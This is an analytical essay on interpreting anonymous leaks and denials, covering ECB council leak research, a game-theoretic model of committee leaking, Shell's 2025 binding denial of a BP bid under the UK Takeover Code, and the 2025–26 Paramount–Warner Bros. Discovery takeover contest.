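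The test also measures prices, and the researchers did not establish whether the unnamed officials described their colleagues' views correctly. An accurate leak would score zero if traders already knew its contents or if it described a view that lost.

The number of leaks was more informative than their average effect on prices. Each additional leak before a meeting was associated with a four to six percentage point higher chance that the council would change policy at that meeting. Insiders on both sides probably talk more when the council is considering a change.

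### Minority members, accidents or plants

Ehrmann and colleagues believe that many of the leaks came from members with minority views. Their evidence is indirect, because the ECB does not publish how individual members voted and nobody can match leaks to losing votes. Leaks before meetings tended to reverse the recent trend in short-term rates, so they contradicted what the public took to be the council's line. Leaks from the majority would presumably have moved rates towards the eventual decision, but these leaks did not. Leaks were also more common when the council was divided. A meeting with dissent had about 0.6 more leaks than one without, a large difference when the average was 1.7.

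Leaks after meetings followed a similar pattern. On 22 July 2021, a few hours after the council issued new guidance on interest rates, Reuters reported that a significant group had objected and that the German and Belgian governors had still not agreed by the end. When no one spoke after a decision, a surprise that moved the two-year rate by one basis point moved the five-year rate by about 1.1 basis points by the end of the day. The five-year rate moved by about 0.8 if a leak followed the meeting, and by nearly 1.4 if a named member spoke. Leaks therefore seem to weaken the official message, which would suit members who had opposed it. However, contested decisions attract more leaks, and traders might have doubted those decisions anyway.

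The leaks could also have been accidents, such as careless remarks to a persistent reporter. The researchers point out that leaks cluster around meetings, partly in the quiet period when ECB rules restrict members' contact with the media. This is weak evidence of intent, because more people handle confidential papers just before a meeting and more reporters call them. Carelessness is a weaker explanation for the link between leaks and disagreement.

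To test the remaining possibility, that the ECB's leadership planted the stories, the researchers examined the statements that named council members made in the 36 hours after each leak. When the president or another executive board member spoke, rates tended to move back, undoing between a tenth and a fifth of the leak's effect at maturities from six months to five years. Statements by national governors had no such effect. If the leadership had planted a story, it would have had little reason to push against it a day later.

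This result is evidence against most leaks being plants, but it is an average, so a sizeable minority could still have been. In March 2011, for example, MNI reported two days before a meeting that the ECB was about to "ratchet up inflation warnings", a story that could easily have come from officials who wanted to prepare the market. A reply from the ECB's leadership also shows only that it disliked the market's reaction, and the leak may still have been true.

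Public statements made before a leak also seem to weaken its effect. Leaks moved rates less when named members had said more in the previous 36 hours, and when they had spoken closer to the leak. One public statement an hour before a leak was associated with a reaction in the two-year rate about 0.15 basis points smaller, roughly a fifth of the average effect.

Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, collected council members' mobile phones at the start of one meeting and rebuked them for leaking, according to a Reuters story excerpted in Cryptocraft's *Lagarde seized ECB colleagues’ handsets to prevent leaks, say sources*. Reuters got the account from two unnamed sources.

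### Why members leak when all of them would prefer silence

*Central Banking with Many Voices* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) presents a model of competitive leaking based on the US Federal Reserve, whose rate-setting committee has up to 19 participants. Vissing-Jorgensen assumes that a disclosure partly constrains the committee, because once insiders have told the market which way it leans, a different decision looks like indecision or incompetence. The Fed's transcripts provide some support for this. In June 2012 Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, complained about heavy press coverage and asked colleagues not to "use the argument that markets expect us to do X or Y".

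The model has two members, a dove who wants a low interest rate and a hawk who wants a high one. Call the rates they prefer on the day of the meeting *d* and *h*, and the rate the committee sets *r*. Each member's loss is

dove: *α*(*r* − *d*)² + *β*(*r* − *m*)²

hawk: *α*(*r* − *h*)² + *β*(*r* − *m*)²

where *m* is what leaks have led the market to believe about the average of the two preferred rates. The first term is the cost of missing the rate a member wants, and the second is the cost of looking inconsistent, which applies only if somebody has leaked. The committee chooses the rate that minimises the two losses added together. With no leak, that is the midpoint between *d* and *h*. After a leak, it is a weighted average of the midpoint and *m*, with weights *α* and *β*.

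Members can shift *m* without lying. A hawk can disclose that the staff's growth forecast is high and keep quiet about a weak jobs report. In the model, this selective disclosure can move the market's belief only a limited distance from the truth.

Suppose the dove expects to want a rate of 3 percent, the hawk expects to want 4 percent, and *α* and *β* both equal 1. Before the meeting, economic news will shift each member's preferred rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. Either member can distort the market's belief by up to half a percentage point.

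If both members stay silent, the committee's expected rate is 3.5 percent. That is half a point from each member's preferred rate, and each member's expected loss, including the uncertainty about the news, is 0.281.

If only the dove leaks, the market comes to believe that the average member wants 3 percent. The committee then sets the rate at about 3.25 percent, a compromise between that belief and its true midpoint. The dove's loss falls to 0.172 while the hawk's rises to 0.672.

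If both leak, the distortions cancel out and the market learns the true midpoint. The expected rate is again 3.5 percent, as it is when nobody leaks, but the committee is less free to respond to news. If news before the meeting raises the midpoint by 0.2 points, the committee will raise the rate by only 0.1, because it doesn't want to surprise a market that insiders have briefed. Each member's expected loss is 0.297.

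| Expected losses (dove, hawk) | Hawk stays silent | Hawk leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Dove stays silent | 0.281, 0.281 | 0.672, 0.172 |
| Dove leaks | 0.172, 0.672 | 0.297, 0.297 |

The dove and the hawk each do better by leaking, whether or not the other does. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither member would change alone, is therefore for both to leak. Both would be better off if neither leaked, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Paul Volcker, then the Fed's chairman, described the reasoning in 1982: "If somebody else is leaking, I'm going to talk to a reporter, too".

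In the model, the two members act at the same time, so neither can benefit from leaking first. Vissing-Jorgensen suggests that leaking first might help in practice if a correction never fully erases the first impression. Members would then race each other to the press.

Leaking is less tempting when members nearly agree, or when a lot of news is still to come, which makes flexibility more valuable. If leaks can be distorted enough, the paper's proof implies that a member gains by being the only one to leak when the gap between the members is more than about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the news, or 0.35 points in this example. (The theorem as printed sets the threshold twice as high.) Below the threshold, neither member gains by leaking if the other stays silent. Members also wouldn't leak if distortion were impossible, because the committee will take everyone's true views into account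 at the meeting anyway, so a lone leak in this model is always slanted.

The extra loss from mutual leaking is only about 6 percent in the example, but the model leaves out damage to the institution's reputation and to frank discussion. Alan Greenspan warned Fed colleagues in 1989 that if their discussions kept leaking, "we're all going to start to shut down".

### Whether leaks lock a committee in

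The ECB evidence fits the model only in part. Leaks are more common when the council disagrees. But if most leaks come from the minority and bind the council, decisions should drift towards the minority's position, and prices should move towards the eventual decision after a leak. Ehrmann and colleagues found no sign of either and concluded that leaks do not bind the council. Perhaps the council cares little about disappointing traders who relied on an anonymous dissenter. Leaks from both sides could also cancel out and leave decisions unchanged, but the market would then learn the truth, and there is no sign of that in the data.

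Rieder and Gnan's study of quiet-period breaches also casts doubt on the lock-in motive at the ECB. It used the rule under which governors take turns losing their vote. Governors without a vote have a particular reason to try to bind their colleagues through the press, but the study found that they did not use the quiet period this way.

The best evidence for lock-in at the Fed concerns official announcements. From 1982 to 1993, the Fed made 62 of its 93 target rate changes between scheduled meetings. It began announcing changes in February 1994, and from then until 2016 it made only 7 of 62 between meetings. Vissing-Jorgensen infers that having to explain a move in public makes the Fed reluctant to make another soon afterwards. It is less certain that anonymous stories have the same effect, although several Fed officials complained that they did.

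Fehrler and Hahn (2020), in *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks*, describe a different kind of lock-in, in which the possibility of a leak makes a committee less likely to change anything. In their model, three experts advise two decision-makers, each of whom can veto a project. A good project benefits society overall but harms one decision-maker's group. If that decision-maker learns which group will lose, they veto the project. Experts who favour a good project therefore keep quiet about it even in a closed meeting, because a colleague might pass on what they say. As a result, fewer good projects go ahead.

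They tested this on 270 people in a laboratory, 90 under each set of rules. Participants shared what they knew about good projects 68 percent of the time when meetings were secret, but only 53 percent when members could leak, about the same as the 52 percent when everything was public. Participants also leaked often, although the theory predicted that the threat alone would be enough to make members guarded. The payoffs assumed that exposure always kills a project, so the experiment shows how people respond to that danger, not how common it is. It also doesn't suggest that a leak commits a committee to the course the leak describes.

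### Reading a leak about a divided group

A leak can accurately report one member's view without helping a forecaster predict the decision. In 2014 the *New York Times* obtained minutes of the ECB's discussions about a failing bank in Cyprus. Business Insider's *The ECB Just Suffered A Stunning Leak* recounted that the minutes showed Jens Weidmann, the head of Germany's central bank, privately arguing for curtailing emergency support. His objection was real, but the council had approved the lending.

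Stories about what officials are "considering" have the same weakness. On 17 January 2023 Bloomberg reported, citing officials with knowledge of the talks, that a half-point rise in February remained likely but that support was growing for a quarter-point rise in March. The ECB raised rates by half a point at both meetings. In October 2014 several sources told Reuters that the ECB was looking at buying corporate bonds and might decide as soon as December. It did not begin buying them until June 2016. Both reports may have been accurate when they appeared.

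The most useful detail in such a story is the size of the faction. The July 2021 report said that all but two of the objectors had come to agree, so readers could see how isolated the holdouts were. By contrast, "several policymakers" could be a small minority or nearly half of a council of more than twenty. It also helps to compare the leak with what named members are saying. In December 2025, according to MNI's *ECB Speak Wrap* (2025), unnamed sources said that the ECB's new projections for 2028 would not yet be key to its decisions. Kocher, a council member, said much the same on the record, so the anonymous version added little.

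News of dissent may still help with other forecasts. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) found that disagreement voiced in the Fed's recorded discussions but not reflected in the vote improved forecasts of the range of possible economic growth, while the committee's published projections did not. But those records cover the whole discussion, and a leaker selects only part of it.

The ECB results also cover only leaks that reached a newswire. Some insiders talk to firms that sell policy intelligence to investors. Jeffrey Lacker resigned as president of the Richmond Fed in 2017 after admitting his part in a 2012 leak to one such firm, Medley Global Advisors. Private leaks may be better informed than published ones. Vissing-Jorgensen reviews evidence that US share prices rose in particular weeks between Fed meetings, with no speeches to explain it, and attributes the pattern to informal contacts.

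### How far this applies to boards and cabinets

Losing factions leak from boards and cabinets too, though the evidence is anecdotal. In Agenda's 2019 article *A Tremendous Insult*, the crisis consultant Davia Temin describes directors who fail to sway a decision and turn to the press to pressure their colleagues. In July 2018 *The Times* reported that Andrea Leadsom, a British cabinet minister, had told colleagues at a cabinet meeting that she "hated" Theresa May's plan for leaving the European Union. Fehrler and Hahn note that the day after the meeting she had publicly called it a good deal for the country. She stayed in the cabinet for another ten months, so a reader who took the leak as a sign that she was about to resign would have been wrong.

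The finding that leaks don't change the result is much less likely to carry over to contests for control. ECB governors keep their jobs whatever traders think, and they can ignore a market that has been misled. But a prime minister's survival depends on what colleagues believe about one another. A report that ministers are losing confidence can persuade others that it is safe to oppose the prime minister, so a faction that was losing when it leaked may win because of the leak. A company's board faces shareholders and rival bidders who can act on a story before the directors meet again.

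A single dissenter on a board of eight has a larger share of the votes than one on a council of 26, but is also easier to identify, which should discourage casual leaking. In a takeover, advisers may also be talking to reporters, so a story about a split board may not have come from the board.

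## Shell and BP, 2025: a sourced report against a binding denial

Companies named in takeover stories usually decline to comment, which does them no harm and gives readers little information. In June 2025 the oil company Shell instead denied a newspaper report that it was in talks to buy its British rival BP, in a statement that barred it from bidding for six months. This was a *binding denial*, meaning one that carries a legal penalty or restriction if the denier acts against it. It is better evidence than an ordinary denial because a company that really was preparing a bid would have had much to lose by making it.

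### From the first report to the formal statement

BP's shares had done badly for years, partly because of a costly move into renewable energy, and the activist investor Elliott was pressing the company to change. In early May 2025 Bloomberg reported that Shell was considering a takeover of BP, according to Offshore's *Shell refutes reported bp acquisition talks* (2025). At that stage the claim was only that Shell was studying whether a deal was feasible. Shell replied that it was "sharply focused on capturing the value in Shell", which neither confirmed nor denied the story.

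On 25 June the *Wall Street Journal* went further, reporting that Shell was in early talks to acquire BP and citing "people familiar with the matter". According to the summary in AJ Bell's *Shell in early stage talks to buy oil rival BP*, representatives of the two companies were actively talking and BP was considering the approach carefully. The *Journal* also reported that the discussions were moving slowly and that a deal was far from certain. Shell gave the paper much the same reply as in May, and BP declined to comment.

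BP's New York shares rose by as much as 10 percent. A Shell spokesperson then told reporters: "This is further market speculation. No talks are taking place." Herron and Mathis (2025) reported in *Shell denies WSJ report speculating bp takeover talks* that the shares were up only 1.2 percent by 12:44 p.m. in New York.

At 7:00 the next morning, an hour before the London market opened, Shell (2025) published a binding statement under Rule 2.8 of the UK Takeover Code. It said that it "has not been actively considering making an offer for BP", had not approached BP or held talks with it about a possible offer, and had no intention of making one. Less than a day earlier, Shell had given an evasive reply, which it followed with a flat denial before issuing the formal statement.

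### What Rule 2.8 forbids

The Takeover Code governs bids for British companies whose shares trade in the UK. A regulator called the Takeover Panel writes and enforces it, and its rules have statutory force, as Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026) explains. In the text of the Code published by the Takeover Panel (2023), a company that announces it does not intend to bid may not, for six months:

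- announce an offer or a possible offer for the target;
- build up a stake of 30 percent or more;
- say anything that raises the possibility of an offer;
- buy assets that make up most of the target's business;
- take any step towards a bid that might let people outside its own small team and immediate advisers learn of it.

Under the last restriction, Shell's staff and bankers could still study BP throughout the six months if they kept the work to themselves.

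Shell also reserved the right to set the bar aside if BP's board agreed, if another company announced a firm offer for BP, if the Panel found a material change of circumstances, or if BP proposed a reverse takeover or a deal letting an investor take control without having to bid for the remaining shares. The exception for board agreement matters most, because it left a friendly merger possible at any time.

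These exceptions follow the model wording in the Takeover Panel's *Note to Advisers in Relation to Rule 2.8 Statements* (2022) almost word for word, and most bidders that walk away reserve the same rights. Their inclusion is therefore not evidence that Shell was keeping its options open.

The model, however, contains only a statement of intention. Shell also said that it had not been considering an offer, had not approached BP and had held no talks. The six-month bar gives readers a reason to believe Shell's stated intention, but it does not punish false statements about the past. British law separately makes it a crime to knowingly mislead investors in order to influence their trading. Shell (2025) also filed the statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and made it part of the documents under which it offers securities to Americans, so a lie could have led to fraud claims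 in the US too.

### Whether all three accounts could be true

The spokesperson's denial, "No talks are taking place", was in the present tense, so it would have been true even if talks had ended the day before. The spokesperson also did not say whether Shell intended to bid, possibly because publicly saying that a company does not intend to bid can itself trigger the six-month bar. The formal statement covered the past as well and ruled out an offer.

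Its key terms also have fairly settled meanings. Under the Takeover Panel's *Practice Statement No 20* (2022), an "approach" normally occurs as soon as a bidder, or someone acting for it, tells a director or adviser of the target that it is considering a possible offer. Even an informal remark in a conversation about something else, with no price mentioned, can count. Shell therefore could not easily have held exploratory talks and then denied an approach on a technicality.

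"Actively considering" is looser. The Panel accepts that companies routinely value possible targets, but treats consideration as active once it becomes more serious. Signs include discussion by the board or senior managers, work by outside advisers, and contact with lenders.

| Possible version of events | *Journal* report | Spokesperson's denial | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and BP were discussing a takeover on 25 June | True | False | False |
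| They had discussed one earlier but had stopped | Out of date | True | False |
| Shell had studied a bid but never contacted BP | False | True | True if the study was not "active" |
| The companies were discussing something else, such as an asset sale | Wrong about the subject | True if "talks" meant takeover talks | True |
| Bankers or investors sounded out BP without Shell's authority | Roughly true | True | True |

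Only the last version comes close to fitting all three accounts, and even then "company representatives" would be an overstatement. Such contacts are plausible, because investment bankers often propose deals that nobody has hired them to arrange. But no public evidence shows that any took place, and fitting every account doesn't make a version likely. The *Journal*'s sources may have mistaken an internal study for talks, or exaggerated it.

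BP's conduct is further evidence against the report. Once a bidder has made an approach, the Code makes the target responsible for announcing it if the news leaks. If BP had been weighing an approach from Shell, it should have announced this within minutes of the *Journal*'s story, but it announced nothing. The *Journal* could still be right if both companies broke the rules, but that is much harder to believe than a single misleading press statement.

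### How a leak can kill a bid or force one into the open

The Code requires an announcement when a leak could leave some investors better informed than others. Once a bidder has approached the target, almost any rumour of a bid, or an unexplained jump in the target's share price, can trigger this duty. Before any approach, the bidder must make the announcement if there are reasonable grounds to think its own actions led to the rumour. A story that names the bidder is normally enough to require an announcement. The Panel doesn't need to find out who spoke to the reporter, and the companies must normally make an announcement even if the story gets the price wrong.

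The announcement must come within minutes and must name the bidder if the companies are in talks. The bidder then has until 5 p.m. on the 28th day to announce either a firm offer or that it will not bid, in which case the six-month bar applies. Only the target's board can ask the Panel for more time.

If BP had named Shell as a possible bidder on 25 June, Shell would have had until 23 July to commit to a deal. Blum (2025), in *Shell denies reports of BP megamerger of Big Oil rivals*, expected the deal to cost more than $80 billion. A bidder that has not arranged its financing or won over its own directors may well give up, so opponents of a deal on either side have a reason to leak it early. A shareholder who wants the target sold also has a reason to leak, because publicity can force a hesitant bidder to declare its intentions.

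On Friday 17 February 2017, after press speculation, Kraft Heinz confirmed that it had proposed a merger with Unilever worth about $143 billion. Unilever had already rejected the proposal and said it saw no merit in it. Kraft Heinz had until 17 March to make a firm offer under the Code, but it withdrew two days later, on Sunday 19 February. A spokesman complained that its interest had become public at a very early stage. The speculation was accurate, and exposure probably hastened the end of the bid, but Unilever's hostility might have stopped the deal anyway.

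Silence after a leak is harder to interpret. The Code doesn't require anyone to deny a false rumour, so a company that is not involved can ignore it. A bidder that drops its plans after a leak can also ask the Panel to excuse it from making an announcement. In return, it accepts the six-month restrictions and may not actively consider a bid for the first three months. The lack of an announcement may therefore mean that the story was false, or that it was true and the leak led the bidder to drop its plans. If the rumours persist, the Panel can still order a statement.

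Shell had no duty to deny a false story, so its statement looks voluntary. The Panel may have pressed for it in private, but neither Shell nor the Panel has said so publicly.

### False denials in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the six-month bar, but it can punish a company for lying about merger talks. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson*. Basic, a maker of materials for industrial furnaces, began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in 1976. During 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978 its board approved an offer of $46 a share. The shareholders who sued had sold at lower prices after the first denial.

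A false statement breaks the securities fraud rules only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Some lower courts had held that merger talks became material only when the two sides agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that test and told courts to consider both how likely the merger was and how much it would matter to the company. Being sold is about the biggest thing that can happen to a small company, so even talks with a modest chance of success can be material. The Court did not decide whether Basic was liable and sent the case back to the lower courts.

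The Court also noted that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to speak, and that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. This gives American companies a strong reason to decline to comment. But they have to do so every time, because if a company denies false rumours and says "no comment" to true ones, investors will soon learn that "no comment" means the rumour is true.

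The two systems therefore make different parts of a denial credible. The American rule penalises false statements of fact, but a company that truthfully denies being in talks can start them the next day. Rule 2.8 restricts what a company can do after a denial, even if the denial was true. Because Shell published its statement in both countries, it risked breaching either rule.

### After the bar lapsed

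The bar ran until 26 December 2025. Ten days before it ended, the *Financial Times* reported what unnamed people said had happened inside Shell. *Shell mergers head left after bid for BP blocked* (Prenesti, 2025) summarises the account. In early 2025, Shell's mergers team, led by Greg Gut, had argued for buying BP while its share price was low and its management in turmoil. Shell's chairman was interested. The chief executive, Wael Sawan, and the finance chief, Sinead Gorman, thought combining the companies would derail their strategy, and in May Sawan decided against a bid. Gut had left by the time of the June statement.

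If this account is right, Bloomberg's story in May was broadly accurate and the *Journal*'s in June probably was not, since Shell is unlikely to have been negotiating a deal that its chief executive had just rejected. The account is also slightly hard to reconcile with Shell's declaration that it "has not been actively considering" an offer, because a proposal that reached the chief executive and divided him from the chairman sounds like more than routine monitoring. Perhaps Shell meant only the weeks since May, or thought the work had never become serious enough to count as active consideration.

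The *Financial Times* account is itself a sourced report about an internal dispute, and its timing is somewhat suspicious. One unnamed person told the paper that Shell was unlikely to bid once the restrictions lifted. If Shell had announced that it did not intend to bid, it would have risked another six-month bar. An anonymous briefing could calm investors without that risk, so this part of the story may have been planted.

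The prediction has held up so far. In April 2026 Shell agreed to buy ARC Resources, a Canadian gas producer, for $13.6 billion plus debt, and completed the purchase on 2 September. BP was still independent in October 2026, when it warned of a write-down of up to $4.5 billion (Norman, 2026, *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn in pivot from green*). No bid followed within a year of the *Journal*'s story, so it was a miss by the test behind the one-in-three base rate for takeover rumours, even if the talks were real.

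The *Journal* does not appear to have retracted the story or publicly defended it. Its sources remain unknown, and it is also unclear whether anyone sounded out BP on Shell's behalf or claimed to. Companies that merge often have to publish a history of their negotiations, but Shell and BP did not merge, so there is no such document. Some later coverage has treated the disputed talks as fact. Blum (2026), in *Shell reverses course in Canada and buys ARC Resources for $14 billion*, wrote that Sawan had "scuttled such talks last year", although Shell's formal position is that there were none.

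## The contest for Warner Bros. Discovery, 2025–26

Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery did merge, and in the process each company published a dated history of the bids, meetings and phone calls. Readers can use these histories to check much of what unnamed people told reporters during the contest, which nobody can do for Shell and BP.

Warner owned the Warner Bros. film and television studios, the HBO Max streaming service and a group of cable channels that included CNN. In June 2025 it announced that it would split in two by mid-2026, separating the studios and streaming from the cable channels. Paramount, whose chief executive was David Ellison, wanted to buy the whole company before the split. Paramount's largest shareholder was his father, Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle.

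- 14 September to 13 October 2025: Paramount privately offered about $19, then $22, then $23.50 a share for the whole company. Warner's board rejected all three offers.
- 21 October: Warner announced that it would consider a sale.
- 20 November: Four bidders made offers. Paramount bid $25.50 a share for everything, and Netflix bid $27 for the studios and streaming alone.
- 4–5 December: Warner signed a deal with Netflix at $27.75 a share on the evening of 4 December, and the two companies announced it the next morning.
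- 8 December: Paramount made a hostile offer of $30 a share, which means that it went directly to Warner's shareholders against the board's wishes.
- 26–27 February 2026: Netflix declined to match an improved offer of $31, and Warner signed with Paramount.

The US Justice Department cleared the Paramount deal on 12 June 2026 (Manfredi, *Justice Department Clears Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger*, 2026). A month later, a dozen states sued to block it (Axios, *States file lawsuit to block Paramount Skydance-Warner Bros. Discovery merger*, 2026). A settlement allowed Paramount to complete the purchase on 6 October (CBS News, *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance*, 2026). The $110 billion price includes Warner's debt; the shares alone cost about $81 billion.

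### Two accounts from interested parties

Paramount first published its account of events on 8 December, in the filing that launched its hostile offer. It gave this account again in its *Proxy Statement* (2026), where it urged Warner's shareholders to vote against the Netflix deal. Warner's board replied to the offer on 17 December. The board's later account, which runs up to the final deal, is in the proxy statement that Warner Bros. Discovery (2026) sent to shareholders in March. By then the board was recommending Paramount's offer, so it had less reason to make Paramount look bad, but it still had to defend having chosen Netflix in December.

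American law penalises false statements in these documents, so outright invention is unlikely. The companies could still choose what to include, and they disagree on a few points. Paramount dates Larry Ellison's first video call with Warner's chief executive, David Zaslav, to 16 September, before Warner rejected the opening offer. Warner dates it to 24 September, two days after the rejection, and says David Ellison asked for the call after learning of the rejection. The order matters because Paramount complains that Warner turned it down without engaging.

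The two companies also disagree about when David Ellison texted Zaslav on 4 December to point out that Paramount had not called its latest bid "best and final". Paramount says he sent the message at about 4 p.m., when Warner's board was starting the meeting at which it chose Netflix. Warner says he sent it at about 5 p.m., when the meeting was well under way.

Each side left out things that the other disclosed. Zaslav told Warner's board that the Ellisons had promised him a pay package worth several hundred million dollars if the companies combined, and that he had told them it was inappropriate to discuss this then. Paramount's history mentions the jobs it offered Zaslav but not the money. Paramount also wrote that it made its first proposal when Warner's shares were "merely" $12.57, although the same document records that they had jumped nearly 30 percent three days earlier.

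A claim is more credible when the opposing company's own account supports it. Paramount complained that Warner's lawyers never sent back an edited draft of any contract during the auction. According to Warner Bros. Discovery's own chronology, its lawyers sent revised drafts to Netflix on 3 December but gave Paramount's lawyers their comments by video and telephone.

### Ten reports and the later record

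The table compares ten claims from press reports with the two companies' accounts. The second column is inferred from who would have known the information and who might have wanted it published.

| Claim | Likely source side | Later record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September: Paramount is preparing a bid | Paramount, its lenders or advisers | Its board approved terms the next day, and Ellison made the offer on 14 September | Accurate |
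| 13 October: Warner has received interest from Paramount | Either | Warner had already rejected two offers, and a third arrived that day | Accurate, but behind events |
| Late October: Warner rejected nearly $24 a share | Either | The board rejected $23.50 on 20 October | Accurate |
| 18 November: Saudi, Qatari and Abu Dhabi funds will back a $71 billion Paramount bid | Unclear | Paramount bid about $67 billion on 20 November, and the funds were in its 1 December bid | Right about the backers, wrong about the price |
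| 20 November: Paramount bid for everything, Netflix and Comcast for studios and streaming | Warner's advisers, who saw every bid | A fourth company bid for the cable channels and a fifth of the rest | Accurate, but missed a bidder |
| 1 December: Netflix's new bid is mostly cash | Netflix or Warner | Cash made up $22.50 of the $27.75, or 81 percent | Accurate |
| By 3 December: Warner favours Netflix | Either | The board voted on 2 December to speed up talks with Netflix | Accurate |
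| 4 December, about 11 p.m.: Netflix has exclusive negotiating rights | Netflix or Warner | Warner signed a full merger agreement with Netflix that evening | Right bidder, wrong stage |
| 5 December: Only Netflix's paperwork was ready to sign | Warner or Netflix | Paramount denies it, and Warner's account is ambiguous | Disputed |
| 16 December: Warner will reject the hostile offer | Warner | It did so the next day | Accurate |

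Seven of the ten were accurate, two were partly right and one remains in dispute. This score is not comparable with the 33 percent rate for takeover rumours, which counts whether a bid followed. The sample also favours accurate reports, because the filings mostly cover events that happened. A false rumour about a company that never contacted Warner would probably leave no trace in them. (They refer to Comcast only as "Company A", a large media conglomerate, so its identity rests on the press reports.)

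The November report about Gulf money is the most useful for judging denials. On 18 November the trade paper *Variety* reported that Paramount was preparing a bid with three Gulf state funds, and Paramount called the story "categorically inaccurate". According to Warner Bros. Discovery, one of Paramount's bankers phoned one of Warner's the same day to discuss who would provide equity financing. Two days later Paramount promised in a written bid that the Ellison family and the investment firm RedBird would fund the full $34.5 billion of equity, but added that it might have other partners by the time a deal was signed. Its bid of 1 December included $24 billion from three Gulf funds.

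The denial may have been technically defensible, since the price in the story was wrong and the funds might not yet have committed. But anyone who took it to mean there would be no Gulf money was proved wrong within two weeks. Unlike Shell's statement about BP, the denial didn't restrict what Paramount could do next.

The late-night story on 4 December, by contrast, understated how far the deal had gone. Exclusivity normally means a seller has agreed to negotiate with only one bidder for a while, and such talks can fail. Warner's board had met at 4 p.m. to approve the final contract, and the companies signed it later that evening. Neither company's history mentions a separate exclusivity agreement with Netflix. Either the sources were a few hours out of date or they described the final contract loosely.

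On 5 December the *Financial Times* quoted a person involved in the negotiations as saying that "Netflix was the only bidder whose paperwork was fully executable that night". Paramount replied that its lenders had signed their commitments and that the remaining contracts were ready to sign. Warner describes some of those documents as drafts, but it objected mainly to the terms. No member of the Ellison family had personally guaranteed the money, a cap limited what the family trust would owe if it broke the contract, and Warner wanted more freedom to manage its debts. The anonymous source gave a simpler explanation, which also made the board look better after it had passed over a $30 offer.

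### How a leak helped to start an auction

The September leak raised Warner's share price before Paramount had made an offer. The shares closed at $12.54 on 10 September and were trading at $19.46 by 15 September (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Paramount rips Warner’s sale ‘process’ as it reveals 2-year-long pursuit*). Paramount's opening offer of $19 was 52 percent above the price before the leak, but slightly below the market price on the first trading day after Ellison made it.

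The leak probably came from someone close to Paramount, since the story appeared before Ellison had made an offer or Paramount's board had approved one. Bank of America and Citigroup were also arranging $32 billion in loans, so quite a few people outside the company must have known. Perhaps somebody was careless, or thought pressure from Warner's shareholders would be worth paying more for. Those shareholders gained most from the story, but that does not show that Warner leaked it.

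The reports of 13 October had a larger effect. Warner Bros. Discovery recorded that Netflix and Company A got in touch after reading them. On 16 October Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, called Zaslav about buying the studios and streaming business, and Company A's chief executive called the same day. Both companies hesitated to negotiate because Warner planned to spin off that business tax-free, and early talks about selling it could have triggered a tax bill.

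Warner's advisers found that spinning off the cable channels instead would leave the studios and streaming in the original company, which could sell them with much less tax. On 20 October the board rejected Paramount's third offer and opened a sale process based on the new structure. Within three weeks Warner's bankers and executives had contacted 13 possible buyers.

At the same meeting the board complained that "extensive media leaks and rumors" about Paramount's offers were disrupting the business. A director or adviser on Warner's side could still have leaked to attract rival bidders, even if the board as a whole disliked the publicity. Paramount's side also had a possible motive, since its offer had a two-day deadline and news of it might have made shareholders press the board to negotiate. Neither account establishes who was responsible.

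The reports seem to have prompted Netflix to enter the contest before Warner had invited anyone to bid, though Netflix might have come forward without them. Rumours did not change the average takeover premium in Ahern and Sosyura's data, but when a leak attracts a rival, the first bidder has to beat an actual offer.

Leaks could also put pressure on bidders once the auction had begun, because none of them could see the others' offers. On 22 November Warner's advisers told Paramount privately that it was "behind other bidders on value". This was true, although such a warning can be a bluff. Stories that Netflix was ahead would have made the warning more believable, whoever supplied them. Paramount raised its bid from $25.50 to $26.50 on 1 December and to $30 on 4 December. Netflix, which had received much gentler feedback, raised its bid by only 75 cents. The effect of the stories cannot be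 separated from that of the private warning.

### Messages sent through the press

On the evening of 3 December, Paramount's lawyers sent Warner a letter alleging that the auction was unfair, and reporters had it by the next morning. The letter used press stories as evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Paramount Calls Warner Bros. Sale ‘Tainted’ in Letter to CEO* (2025) quoted the letter's claim that the unfairness had become clear "through media reporting and otherwise". The letter also cited the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* on a meeting at which Warner executives had apparently discussed concerns about Paramount with European Union officials.

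The letter was right that Warner preferred Netflix. On 2 December the board had decided to speed up talks with Netflix, and on 3 December it told its advisers to finish the contract as soon as possible. No court has decided whether this was unfair. In January Paramount sued Warner's directors, alleging that they had withheld information from shareholders, but the court refused to hear the case quickly, and Paramount dropped it after winning the company.

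Several parties could have given the letter to reporters, including the law firms that received it. Paramount had the clearest motive, because the letter would help it justify a lawsuit or a hostile offer. The letter did not stop the Netflix deal. Warner's lawyers replied that the board had met its obligations, and the board approved the contract that afternoon. In his text message that day, Ellison asked Zaslav to overlook "the noise of the last 24 hours".

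Three weeks earlier, on 13 November, Warner's chairman emeritus, John Malone, had discussed Netflix's merits as a bidder in a CNBC interview and complained that Paramount had interrupted the planned split. Malone took part in the working group that reviewed the first bids, so even without an anonymous source, an attentive reader could have suspected which way Warner was leaning.

Cinema owners and many film-makers feared that Netflix would send Warner's films straight to streaming. In November reporters learned that Netflix had assured Warner it would keep releasing the studio's films in cinemas, and Netflix made a similar public commitment when it announced the deal. Warner's chronology lists prices, fees and contract terms for each bid but contains nothing about cinemas. The story may therefore have been meant more for Hollywood and the regulators than for Warner's board, though this is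 an inference. Netflix never took over the studio, so nobody can say whether it would have kept the promise.

By mid-December the argument had moved to Paramount's financing. On 16 December, Bloomberg Law's *Warner Bros. Readies Paramount Rejection on Funding, Terms* (2025) cited unnamed people who said that Warner would reject the hostile offer because of concerns about funding and other terms, and might file its response the next day. The board approved the rejection that day and filed it on 17 December, so the report was right about the decision, the reasons and the timing. The story looks planted, because it presented Warner's reasons sympathetically a few hours before the official version, but that is a guess.

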